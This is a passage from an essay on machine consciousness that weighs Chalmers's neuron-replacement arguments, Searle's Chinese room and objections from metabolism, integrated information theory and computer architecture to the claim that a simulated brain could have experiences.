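A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so operating on one per second would take about 2,700 years. At every stage, Fred's muscles receive the same signals they would have received anyway, so he walks and talks as before. Anyone who thinks the final system has no experiences needs to explain what happened to Fred's experiences.

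The person at the end may no longer be Fred, but Searle claimed that the pipes have no mind at all, so even a new person in Fred's body would be a problem for his argument.

The electronic neuron that restored the rhythm of a lobster's stomach circuit was a very small step of this kind. It did a neuron's electrical job, but the experiment could not test for feelings, because the circuit had no way to report any.

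### Bright red and pale pink

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses silicon chips instead of homunculi. (*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.) He argues that experience depends only on a system's *functional organisation*, the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. If he is right, two systems with the same organisation, in matching states, have the same experiences whatever they are made of.

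Each chip has tiny transducers that turn electrical signals and ions into digital signals, and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical outputs. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, engineers can remove the transducers between them and connect the chips with a wire. By the end, transducers remain only where the brain meets the body.

The first chip needs boundary equivalence with a neuron because the living cells around it respond only to real voltages and chemicals. Once every neuron has been replaced, the brain needs boundary equivalence only at the nerves that lead to the body, and everything inside it needs only the right structure.

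The original person is at a basketball game, enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms and suffering from a throbbing headache. If the all-silicon brain, which Chalmers calls Robot, experiences nothing, these experiences have to disappear somewhere between the person and Robot, either suddenly or gradually.

If the experiences disappear suddenly, replacing one neuron in 86 billion would end a whole field of experience. We could then switch someone's experience of the uniforms on and off by swapping one neuron for a chip and back again. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps, and any place for the jump would be arbitrary.

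If the experiences fade, then Joe, who is about halfway between the original person and Robot, sees a tepid pink where the original person sees bright red, and his headache is only a mild twinge. But Joe has the same functional organisation as the original person, so he still praises the bright uniforms and complains about his head. He is wrong about everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are rational and paying attention. He concludes that Robot must be conscious.

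Chalmers makes a claim about the laws of our world. He accepts that a Robot without experiences is logically possible, and he calls his reasoning a plausibility argument, not a proof.

### A switch between red and blue

Someone could accept that Robot is conscious but say that it sees blue where we see red. Chalmers's second argument deals with this case. If we check the series of brains when 10% of the neurons are chips, then 20%, and so on, at least one step of 10%, or 8.6 billion neurons, must make a noticeable difference to the colour as it changes from red to blue.

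In the next step of the thought experiment, engineers build a chip version of that tenth of the brain, install it beside the original, and add a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience of the uniforms from red to something bluer, and flipping it again changes it back. The person is looking straight at the uniforms but doesn't notice, because noticing would require a change in the brain's organisation, which has stayed the same. Chalmers calls these changing experiences *dancing qualia* and considers them even less believable than Joe's case.

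According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), Chalmers has changed his mind and now prefers the fading version of the argument. I think he is right. The other version relies on someone noticing a change, which requires comparing the present with a memory, and people often miss large changes in front of them, whereas Joe could be wrong about his headache without comparing anything.

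### Could Joe really be so wrong?

People with Anton syndrome are blind after brain damage but insist that they can see. Mogensen points out that Chalmers therefore has to explain why Joe's mistake is much harder to believe than theirs. The obvious explanation is that their brains are damaged, while Joe's works normally. Ned Block objects that, on a natural reading, the processes Joe uses to examine his own experiences are malfunctioning badly. Chalmers can call these processes healthy only by assuming that their health depends on nothing but functional organisation, which his critics deny.

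The evidence that conscious beings judge their experiences well also comes entirely from beings with brains made of neurons. It is reasonable to extend that evidence to Joe, but no one like him has been observed.

In 1992, Searle imagined a patient who notices that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice describe a red object. This patient is not mistaken about his experience, so Chalmers's objection doesn't apply to him. But the thought "I can't see" would have to occur in his brain without affecting any neuron's firing or any chip's output, and it is hard to see where a physicalist like Searle could locate such a thought.

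Mogensen offers a more careful way to resist the argument. Suppose that conscious experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to replacing tiny pieces of a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point, it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

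As a rough illustration, suppose that every reasonable definition of "brain activity" sets the limit somewhere between 30% and 70% chips, with the limits spread evenly over that range. When 40% of Joe's neurons are chips, his activity still qualifies as brain activity under three quarters of the definitions. At 60%, it qualifies under only one quarter. On some theories of vagueness, "Joe has the full, bright experience" is then true to degree 0.75 and later 0.25. No pale experience ever replaces the bright one, and there is no particular neuron whose loss definitely ends it.

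Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp limits that we can't discover, so on their view one neuron would make the difference. Mogensen offers a second comparison for them. If you repeatedly copy out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow until the writing is too faint to be a sentence. Joe's experience might similarly keep presenting bright uniforms until the brain activity that carries it is too depleted to carry any experience.

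For these replies to work, Mogensen has to assume that activity in one part of the brain produces experience only as part of a whole pattern. He calls this *neural holism* and admits that it is controversial. Without it, if surgeons replaced all the neurons for vision first, we would expect Joe to hear the crowd but see nothing, and he would again be badly wrong about his experience.

His argument also requires that consciousness can sometimes be a matter of degree or indefinite, which Chalmers denies. He has a reasonable evolutionary argument against Chalmers's view. Life developed from single cells to humans in small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious ancestors would be surprising.

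Mogensen's reply shows that the view that consciousness is a kind of brain activity doesn't lead to Joe's strange condition. That should satisfy someone who already holds the view, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a chip could do a neuron's job exactly. Cao (2022) doubts this, as Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Cao thinks that only biological material may be able to perform the functions that matter for a mind. Her view differs from the one Pelczar attributes to Block, that living matter adds something besides its functions. Cao can agree with functionalists that function is what counts and still doubt that silicon could have the right functions.

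Adenosine is a good example of the problem. Neurons use a molecule called ATP for energy, and they also release some of it. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes how the released ATP breaks down into adenosine, which slowly reduces firing in nearby cells. A chip that handled only electrical pulses would leave out this effect. Coffee works largely by blocking adenosine receptors, so Joe's chips would also have to respond properly to coffee.

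Chalmers can add an adenosine sensor and a supply of ATP to the chip. He already says that we should replace glial cells too if they play a part, since they support neurons and may influence their signals. But each addition makes the chip more like a neuron. Each connection between a chip and a living cell also needs a transducer for every chemical that matters, and there would be about 300 trillion of these connections if each neuron has about 7,000 connections and the surgeons have replaced half of the neurons at random.

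He can also reply that the chips need to match neurons only finely enough to preserve everything the person does or would do. Brains are noisy, so many molecular details probably make no lasting difference. This reply is plausible for one conversation, but less so for a lifetime of sleep, fevers, anaesthetics and coffee, all of which affect behaviour through chemistry.

Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle could still be true even if Cao were right, because the principle is only that a silicon system would have the same experiences if it had the same organisation. But the principle would then not help anyone build a conscious machine from chips.

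Cao's objection is less of a problem for a complete simulation of a brain. A program can represent adenosine and caffeine as numbers, and it contains no living cells that need the real molecules. However, if nobody could make chips that work among living neurons, we could not reach the complete simulation by the small steps that made Chalmers's argument persuasive.

### From a brain of chips to a program

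Robot has 86 billion separate chips that send signals to each other, and it drives a real body, unlike a simulated brain on a laptop. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, reports that Chalmers nevertheless concludes more generally that the right kind of computation will have a mind. This conclusion needs the further premise that the organisation of Robot's chips survives when one computer does all their work.

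Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that simulating a brain isn't enough to produce understanding. He was responding to critics who proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle imagined running it on water pipes. A man receives Chinese symbols and looks up which valves to open and close. Each water connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and once the man has turned the right valves, a Chinese answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the two together don't understand it either, because the man could in principle memorise the whole system and operate it in his imagination, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain, because it copies the pattern of firing but not the causal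 powers that produce mental states.

The man's ignorance proves little, because Fred's homunculi don't know what Fred is thinking either, and no single neuron understands Chinese. Searle's argument therefore depends on the claim that the whole system of pipes understands nothing, which most people find obvious. But the pipes are far slower than we tend to imagine. If each neuron fires once a second and the man turns one valve a second, he needs about 19 million years to reproduce one second of the speaker's thought.

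Chalmers discusses a similar example of Block's, in which the people of China act as the neurons of one brain. He accepts that it seems absurd for them to produce a single conscious mind, but says it seems equally absurd for 10^11 neurons to do so, even though they do. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about pipes, though it doesn't show that the intuitions are wrong.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers tries to connect the brain to Searle's room by small steps. First, tiny demons replace the neurons, as in Cuda's story. Then one demon takes over a neighbour's job as well as its own, keeping a written record of the state of each neuron it represents. This continues until only one demon is left, running around the skull to read and update billions of slips of paper. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, and the last demon does much the same work as the man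 in the room.

If this is right, we can ask again whether the experience faded or suddenly stopped. But a system's behaviour can stay the same while its organisation changes, as Pelczar's version of the well-known Blockhead example shows. A computer controls a person's body by radio, using a huge set of spreadsheets. In each sheet, the first column lists possible states of the senses, the second gives a signal for the muscles, and the third gives the number of the next sheet. The computer finds the matching row, sends the signal and opens the next sheet. Whoever wrote the spreadsheets chose the entries so that the body behaves exactly as it did with its original brain.

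The number of rows grows very quickly. If the senses have only 1,000 possible states every tenth of a second, there are 10^30 possible histories after one second. Still, we could replace a brain with spreadsheets one region at a time without changing the person's behaviour, and the result would have almost none of the brain's internal organisation.

*Input–output functionalists* say that a body with this controller has a mind like ours, and Pelczar defends a modified form of their view. *Mainstream functionalists*, among whom he includes Chalmers, think that it may have no mind because its internal workings are wrong. To extend the argument from chips to a program, they therefore need to show that the demon and its slips, or a processor and its memory, still have the organisation of the separate neurons, since behaviour alone isn't enough.

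### Control and milk

Searle compared simulating a mind to simulating the production of milk. Dennett thought this was the wrong comparison because a brain's job is to control a body, and a controller produces control, not a substance that a simulation would leave out.

In a debate with Searle published in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett pointed out that a running program with the right transducers can control an oil refinery, and that this control is real, not simulated. He reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could, in principle, control everything a human body does. Dennett then asked what the original brain had that the chip lacked. If it was a physical power, he argued, outsiders should be able to detect its effects, and he asked where those effects would appear and what they would do.

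Searle replied that he did not believe in any such fluid. In his view, neurons cause thirst, and thirst is a higher-level feature of the brain, just as liquidity is a feature of water that depends on its molecules. He also saw nothing strange about two systems controlling a body equally well when only one has a mind. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles.

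The locomotive example answers part of Dennett's challenge. Anyone who opens the firebox can see which locomotive runs on steam, and a neuroscientist could likewise tell neurons from chips. But the two locomotives also differ in their paint, which has nothing to do with steam. Searle still has to explain why the difference between neurons and chips matters to having a mind, rather than being irrelevant like the paint.

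Dennett's argument has a similar gap. He says that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, because it keeps you alive, helps you grow and tastes good. That seems right, but those powers are mostly chemical, and a program that controlled a kitchen would not have them. To conclude that a controller has a mind, Dennett needs the premise that the powers of control are the only ones that matter for minds. He says he doesn't believe in any others.

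Real brains do release substances, such as oxytocin, a hormone that makes milk flow in nursing mothers. Dennett can count this as control too, because the hormone works as a signal to the breast. A simulated brain would need a supply of oxytocin to send that signal, just as it would need electrodes to move an arm.

Suppose engineers connect a simulated brain to a person's nerves, and the person's arm lifts a cup of coffee. Dennett and Searle both expect the cup to rise, because both accept that a computer can control a body. Dennett thinks the person enjoys the coffee, while Searle thinks there may be nobody there to enjoy it, and watching the cup rise can't settle their disagreement.

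### What the storm leaves out

The storm comparison was still common in 2026. The neuroscientist Anil Seth used it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, takes Seth to be making the modest point that a simulation doesn't automatically have all the properties of its target. Reichert accepts this but objects to treating the comparison as a refutation of functionalism.

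He distinguishes two ways to read it. One is that simulated consciousness isn't consciousness. This is true by definition if "simulated" means fake, and no functionalist claims otherwise. The other is that a simulated brain isn't conscious because it isn't a brain. This needs an extra premise, such as "only brains are conscious", which is what the two sides disagree about.

Reichert makes the same complaint about anyone who assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious. On his account, functionalists think that the brain performs some function or computation that matters for consciousness, and they are interested in detailed simulation only as one way to make sure that a computer performs it too. The simulated calculator really calculates, so he asks whether consciousness is more like the calculation or more like the calculator's plastic and wires.

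Chalmers argues for the view that a simulated brain would have a mind, rather than assuming it. He uses two thought experiments, one about Joe, who has had some of his neurons replaced by silicon chips, and one about a switch that alternates between part of a brain and a silicon copy of it. Some of his opponents also offer arguments besides the analogy that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

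### Does a computation need an observer?

Lerchner argues that computation isn't something that physical systems do by themselves. Voltages vary continuously, and someone has to divide them into a limited set of meaningful states before there are any symbols to compute with. He calls this person the *mapmaker*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A physical process counts as a computation only if a mapmaker interprets it.
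2. A mapmaker must already have experiences.
3. So computation can't be what produces experience in the first place.

He doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious. He thinks that if a machine ever had experiences, its physical make-up would produce them, not its program.

*From Maps to Metabolism* supports the first premise with an electronic gate that has two inputs. The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same gate computes "or".

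The example shows that the words "and" and "or" depend on how we label the voltages. But the output voltage depends on the input voltages in the same way whichever labels we choose. Chalmers's functional organisation includes only that dependence and leaves the labels out. The division into two states isn't entirely our choice either, because the next gate in a working circuit responds almost identically to 4.8 volts and 5 volts, whether or not anyone is watching. (Chalmers's rules about what would have happened otherwise also exclude most of the far-fetched mappings that make a rock compute.)

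Kanai, who defends a view called intrinsic computational functionalism, answers Lerchner, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." *From Maps to Metabolism* replies that Kanai still has to say which mechanisms have "the right organisation". That phrase describes a type, which is an abstraction, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it.

This reply proves too much, because it would apply equally to storms. "Storm" is also a type, and a storm over Glasgow shares hardly any molecules with one over Lima. Meteorologists decided what to call a storm, but storms blow down trees whether or not anyone classifies them. If physical organisation can belong to storms without an observer, it can belong to circuits too. Lerchner may still be right that this kind of organisation isn't enough for experience, but he would need a different argument to show it.

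Even if computation isn't enough for consciousness, it could still contribute. Chrisley points out that driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Formula One race, since you also need skill and a good pit crew, but it doesn't follow that a McLaren can't win or that the car makes no difference. A conscious machine might need both the right computation and something else, such as the right kind of body. *From Maps to Metabolism* answers that the physical processes alone would produce the consciousness, and that calling some of them computation adds nothing. That view of causes is possible, but it doesn't rule out the machine Chrisley has in mind.

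### Does a mind have to be alive?

*From Maps to Metabolism* also proposes, as a general test, that a system instantiates a process only if it *is* that physical process. A storm is pressure differences, rising air and moving moisture. A weather program consists of changing voltages, a different process, and making the program more detailed will never turn them into moving air. According to the paper, the same must be true of consciousness.

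The test works for storms but not for sums. A laptop simulating a calculator goes through a different physical process from the calculator, yet it still gets the sum right. Applying the test to consciousness therefore assumes that consciousness is more like a storm than a sum, which is the assumption Reichert objected to.

We also need to know which physical process to look for, since no two brains go through exactly the same one. *From Maps to Metabolism* proposes metabolism. A living cell makes and repairs the molecules that do its making and repairing, while a laptop doesn't make its own chips. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called this self-production *closure to efficient causation*. His student Aloisius Louie developed a mathematical proof that, according to the paper, shows that closure is all or nothing, so nobody can reach it gradually by adding mechanical parts.

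The proof is about which systems produce themselves, so even if it is sound, it doesn't show that only those systems have experiences. Metabolism alone doesn't seem to be enough for experience either, because patients under general anaesthesia still metabolise while feeling nothing, and bacteria metabolise too.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, deal with anaesthesia by distinguishing two meanings of "experience". One is how things feel, which disappears under anaesthesia. The other is undergoing the process of staying alive, which continues, and they use "consciousness" for this second kind. They are right that nobody has established as scientific fact that minds can exist in any suitable material. But if consciousness means undergoing the process of staying alive, it is unsurprising that computers lack it, and we can still ask whether a computer could feel anything. Bekkers and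 Ciaunica say that feelings in a machine without life would be so unlike ours that we should use another word for them, which doesn't settle whether a machine could have them.

*From Maps to Metabolism* also mentions an experiment in which living rat neurons, grown on electrodes, received signals from a mobile robot and controlled its movements. The system showed no sign of understanding or of purposes of its own. The paper concludes that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. But neurons in a dish also lack the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have predicted the same result.

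Fred is a harder case for the metabolic view. When surgeons replace his first neuron with a chip, he acquires a part that his body can't make or repair. If consciousness required every part of him to belong to the self-producing whole, he would lose it at once, but people with electrodes in their brains to treat Parkinson's disease are plainly conscious. A defender can say that the chip isn't part of the organism and that the living remainder still produces itself. But as the surgeons continue, the living part of Fred's brain shrinks to nothing, while his heart and liver go on metabolising.

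If those organs are enough to keep the whole system closed, a Fred with a brain made entirely of chips still passes the metabolic test. If they aren't, closure has to fail at some point during the operations. Because closure is supposed to be all or nothing, defenders of the metabolic view can't use Mogensen's answer that Fred gradually becomes a borderline case. Adding one more chip would end his experiences suddenly, which Chalmers found hard to believe.

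## Do a computer's parts interact as the simulated parts do?

Chalmers's Robot has a separate chip for every neuron, but a laptop that simulates a brain has a memory full of numbers and a processor that fetches the numbers, changes them and puts them back. The processor seems to do all the acting, whereas neurons in a brain act on one another. The second step of the cup argument requires a machine that preserves the interactions of the original parts. If the simulated parts never interact, an ordinary computer fails at that step, whether or not it has motors.

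### One synapse in a laptop

Suppose whenever neuron A fires, it raises the voltage of neuron B by half a millivolt. In a brain, A's pulse releases a chemical that opens ion channels in B, and B's voltage rises from −65 to −64.5 millivolts.

A program can store three numbers for this: a 1 to show that A has just fired, 0.5 for the strength of the connection, and −65 for B's voltage. The laptop then goes through roughly these steps, fetching an instruction from memory before each one:

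1. The processor copies A's 1 into a *register*, a small store inside the processor.
2. It copies the 0.5 into a second register and multiplies the two numbers.
3. It copies B's −65 into a third register.
4. A circuit called an adder combines −65 and 0.5.
5. The processor writes the result, −64.5, into the memory cells that hold B's voltage.

The processor then uses the same registers and adder for the next pair of neurons. A brain has some 600 trillion connections, at about 7,000 for each neuron. A single processor that handled a billion a second would need about a week to update each connection once, and it would use the same adder every time. In the brain, each connection has its own chemicals and channels, and all the connections can work at once.

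### Whole states and separate parts

In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) points out that this matters for Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. He grants for the sake of argument that anything with the right structure would have experiences like ours, then asks whether a general-purpose computer acquires that structure by simulating a brain.

He accepts that the computer as a whole meets a decoding condition like the one for the spring. We can pair each of its states with the brain states that fit its next printout, and the pairing still holds as the states change. But this pairing leaves out how the parts produce the next state.

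Beisbart uses the example of a simulation of particles that pull on each other. A particle's position depends on the previous positions of all the particles and the forces between them, but the register that holds this position gets its value from one or two other registers and an instruction to add. The stored instructions are also physical parts of the computer and affect what the registers do, but nothing in the simulated system corresponds to them. The computer may also store the particle's position in different places at different times. Beisbart concludes that if we divide the brain and the computer into their natural parts, they don't implement the same combinatorial-state automaton, the abstract machine that Chalmers uses to define causal topology.

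As a defender could point out, the instructions have a partial counterpart in the chemistry of a synapse, which also determines what B does with A's signal. But each synapse has its own chemistry, while the computer can use one stored copy of the instructions for all 600 trillion synapses.

Beisbart also argues more generally that we shouldn't expect the computer states we have paired with experiencing brain states to have experiences in common. Those computer states will look like a jumble to anyone who examines the hardware. He compares the collection to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue, because we don't base predictions on such artificial properties. And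 if only the natural properties of the hardware matter, a computer simulating a galaxy should be conscious if one simulating a brain is, because the two have much the same natural properties.

The comparison with "grue" is too harsh. The hardware states in which a calculator program has reached the answer 12 are also a jumble, because the program may store the answer in different places. But they all lead to "12" appearing on the screen, and we can safely predict that effect. A jumbled collection of states can therefore matter for some properties. It is harder to say whether it can matter for experience, because experience isn't an output that the computer displays.

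### Neurons on strings

In *Minds and Material Composition*, Blackmon (2010) describes a thought experiment that keeps the real neurons but removes their interactions. He starts with one neuron that sits a few inches outside the head and exchanges signals with its former neighbours through a circuit. This change seems harmless. Then he cuts all the connections between the neurons and wires each one to a master computer, which makes the neuron fire exactly when it would have fired with the connections intact. The computer takes no input and works through a fixed list, and Blackmon says it could be as simple as the cylinder of a music box. The neurons now fire in the original pattern, but no neuron affects another, just as the bulbs around a theatre sign don't light each other.

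If the pattern of firing is enough for experience, this "de-integrated brain" still has the experience that the intact brain had. Blackmon shows that this has very odd consequences. The neurons could be scattered between Mars and Venus and still have that experience. The master computer isn't needed either, since some neurons in other people's heads happen to be firing just as yours are. A collection of most of your neurons and a few of theirs would have the same pattern, and so the same experience. There would be an enormous number of such collections.

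The alternative is that activity has to *spread* from neuron to neuron. Suppose the master computer stops its signals and restores the old connections at the same instant. The person should suddenly wake up, although no neuron has changed its state or behaviour. Blackmon thinks this looks like magic. He compares it to a wife becoming a widow when her husband dies in another city, which changes nothing in her at that moment. He tentatively suggests that the signals passing between the neurons are part, or perhaps all, of what has the experience.

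That solution makes the second answer much less magical, because signals are physical and the de-integrated brain lacks the right ones. You can also tell the two brains apart by giving one neuron an extra jolt. Its neighbours respond in the intact brain, but in the de-integrated brain the neurons on the wires keep firing according to the list.

The laptop does better on this test than the music box. If you change A's stored 1 to a 0 just before the update, B stays at −65, and everything that depends on B comes out differently. So the laptop is more than a theatre sign, because its simulated neurons do affect each other. But they do so only through the processor, and the question is whether that is enough.

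### Integrated information

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* gives a definite answer. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) start from properties that they think every experience has. Two of these are that an experience is a single whole and that it has certain contents and no others. For example, you see the left and right sides of a room together, not as two experiences. They infer that whatever physically underlies an experience must have matching properties, so its parts must affect each other as a single whole, and there must be a fact about which parts belong to it.

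The theory measures wholeness by cutting connections. For example, two units that are each on or off might copy each other at every step. Cutting the connection from the first to the second and feeding the second random signals instead makes its next state random. Cutting the other connection does the same to the first unit. But if only the second unit copies the first, cutting the path from the second to the first changes nothing, because the second never influenced the first. The theory scores a system by the cut that changes the least, so this pair scores zero. So does any *feed-forward* system, in which influence never returns to where it started.

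Among overlapping groups of parts, only the one with the highest value of this score, φ, has an experience. A second number, Φ, adds up all the causes and effects that the parts of that group specify, and how these overlap. Φ depends heavily on how the parts are wired. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two networks of six units each. The mostly feed-forward network has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, and the one with many loops has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

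Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply this to a computer that simulates a brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They say the computer would not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. The computer is as real as the brain, but we have to examine its transistors, not the neurons it simulates. They suspect the transistors would break up into many tiny groups, partly because each circuit element connects to only a few others, while a neuron connects to thousands.

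The star is a slightly misleading comparison for this theory. Rewiring a laptop couldn't give it the gravity of a star, because gravity depends on mass and energy. But *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, according to the theory, a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as ours would be conscious as we are. Under the theory, the obstacle to consciousness in ordinary computers is how their parts are connected, not the silicon itself.

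### Four units and 117

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through a case small enough to calculate. The target system, PQRS, has four on-off units that affect each other in loops. The host is a very basic stored-program computer with 117 units, programmed to do exactly what PQRS does.

Chandaria and colleagues report that PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, while the computer, despite having 29 times as many units, has less than 6. Tononi and colleagues add that the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Only parts of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, are integrated at all. These parts would have the same causal structure if the computer were simulating another system, so that structure reflects nothing about PQRS.

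Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. They think a computer could copy all of our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

Chandaria and colleagues point out that the two systems are "functionally equivalent" only in the sense that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and that they don't go through the same algorithm. Chalmers never claimed that matching outputs are enough, so the calculation counts against his view only if the computer also has the organisation of PQRS at some level. Whether it does is part of what the two sides dispute.

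The answer also depends on Φ being the right measure, and Φ gives some surprising results. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of simple units. Each unit responds to its own state and those of its next two neighbours clockwise, and switches on if an odd number of the three are on. If every unit is on, the ring never changes, because three is an odd number. Mayeux proved that in this state a ring of 20 units has a Φ of more than 26 million, and a ring of 40 has a Φ of more than 10^46.

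Supporters accept such cases. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) says that a system that does nothing may still be conscious, with an experience of "pure presence". But someone who finds it absurd that a laptop could be conscious will probably find it just as absurd that 40 switches that stay on could be.

### Does it matter that everything goes through the processor?

One reply is that the simulated causes work through real ones. A's memory cell affects B's through the processor, but A's neuron also affects B's through an intermediate, a chemical. An intermediate step doesn't usually stop one thing from causing another. If you write to a friend and she comes to visit, your letter caused her visit, even though it went through a sorting office that handles everyone's post.

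The comparison with a sorting office is imperfect, because a sorting office only passes letters on, while the processor also works out what B does next and changes B's memory cell accordingly. Someone who thinks the computer's parts do interact like the simulated ones can accept this and count B as the memory cell together with whatever updates it. But the same processor updates A and every other neuron, so it would be part of all of them, and they would no longer be separate.

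Chalmers holds that the computer still has the right causal pattern when described at a suitable level. If we look at the memory only once per complete update of all the neurons, B's new voltage depends on its old voltage and on which neurons were firing, just as in the brain. If we look at every tick of the processor's clock instead, nearly all of the memory is idle while a few registers change very quickly. Both descriptions are true of the same laptop, and Chalmers's argument requires only the first.

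Integrated information theory allows descriptions as coarse as the first. Tononi and colleagues let a group of small units count as one large unit, and a long interval count as one step. However, the parts of each large unit must affect each other, and the 64 capacitors that store B's voltage don't. The theory also accepts only the description with the highest φ. Chalmers requires only that the brain's pattern exist at one level, whatever happens at other levels.

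The two sides are closer than they sound. Chandaria and colleagues classify integrated information theory as a kind of functionalism because it says that systems with exactly the same cause–effect structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of. The two sides disagree about which structure to compare. Tononi and colleagues defend their choice by saying that an experience is definite, so its physical basis must be too. That seems a large step, since an experience may have definite contents even if no law picks out the physical description with the highest score.

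### Unfolding a loop

Another reply is that nobody could test whether the wiring matters. For example, a light that stays on for three ticks of a clock after you press a button can be built in two ways. The first uses a counter that goes to 3 when you press the button and then counts down to 0. The counter's present value determines its next value, so it contains a loop. The second uses a chain of three units. Pressing the button switches on the first unit for one tick, then the second, then the third, and the light is on whenever any of them is. The chain contains no loops, but the two lights behave identically for every sequence of presses.

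Replacing loops with chains in this way is called *unfolding*. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), written by supporters of the theory, compares a network with loops to a feed-forward one that gave the same responses over at least four time steps. The feed-forward network needs longer chains for a longer memory. If the method worked for a brain that updated every millisecond, a one-minute memory would take 60,000 units for each neuron, or about 5 × 10^15 in all. But the theory gives the unfolded network a score of zero however big it is.

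In 2019, Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do. An unfolded copy of a person would say and do the same things, including saying "I can see red". If we trust these reports, the copy is conscious and the theory is false. If we don't, we lose the evidence that was supposed to support the theory. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) strengthens the objection by describing feed-forward systems that also match the original's changes of internal state, so those changes can't distinguish the two either.

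A supporter of the theory can answer that we should test it on people first and then apply it to machines. This is a normal way to do science, and it could show that the theory fails for brains. It is less clear that it could show the theory is right about computers, because in a healthy person integration occurs together with neurons, metabolism and the right algorithm, and researchers would have to find out which of these is responsible.

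The objection is also a problem for mainstream functionalists such as Chalmers, who see a difference between a person and the controller made of spreadsheets. If nobody can test differences that have no effect on behaviour, nobody can test that one. The unfolding argument therefore gives more support to people who think only behaviour matters than to these functionalists.

### What would happen if you interfered?

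Kanai and Shuqin Ma try to keep the inner organisation without leaving it to an observer. In earlier work they had defined a system's states entirely by its future behaviour. Two states x and y count as the same if

b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w

where w is a possible sequence of inputs and b is the output that would follow it. For the chain of three units, it makes no difference whether you pressed the button once just now or also a tick earlier, since the light will go out at the same time. The chain's eight possible states therefore reduce to four, which match the counter's 3, 2, 1 and 0. By this definition, the chain and the counter are the same machine.

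*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* responds to that result by proposing a stricter test. Besides changing the inputs and watching the outputs, we should change some of the system's internal states and see how the others respond. Switching on the chain's third unit doesn't affect the first two, while changing one of the counter's digits can change the other. The states must also make a difference to how the system itself responds, and not just be groupings that suit an observer. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any system organised this way is conscious, even if we call it a simulation. They don't claim that every simulation is organised this way, and they say that a stored-program computer may or may not be.

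This is hard to decide because the answer depends on which parts of the computer we interfere with. In the simulated synapse, changing A's number has the right effect on B's, and weakening their connection from 0.5 to 0.4 affects only that connection, as in the brain. But if one transistor in the adder gets stuck, all 600 trillion connections can go wrong together, which no single faulty synapse would do to a brain. So the laptop has the brain's organisation if we interfere only with the stored numbers, but not if we also interfere with the processor. Kanai and Ma leave the choice to a theory of consciousness. Asking which interventions count is more precise than asking whether something is "only a simulation", but Chalmers and Tononi would choose different ones.

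### One physical part for each simulated part

Most of these objections don't apply to a machine with a separate device for every neuron and connection for every synapse. Beisbart sets such machines aside at the start because their hardware may resemble a brain too closely for his argument to work. Under integrated information theory, such a machine could be conscious if its causal structure were close enough to a brain's. Chalmers would agree that it could be conscious, since his Robot is a machine of this kind. People who think that a mind needs metabolism would still object, but their objection isn't about processors.

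A "brain-like" chip doesn't necessarily qualify. To save space, some of these chips use one circuit to update hundreds of neurons in turn, which is the shared adder again on a smaller scale. A large supercomputer is also an intermediate case, because it has many processors but each one simulates a great many neurons. This sharing need not matter for Chalmers, but it could matter a great deal for Tononi and colleagues. To find out, we would have to calculate φ for the actual circuits, which nobody can do for anything so large.

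In the coil and capacitor that imitated a block on a spring, charge and current affect each other without a processor between them. The circuit therefore meets the requirement that the laptop seems to fail, but it still doesn't push the cup.
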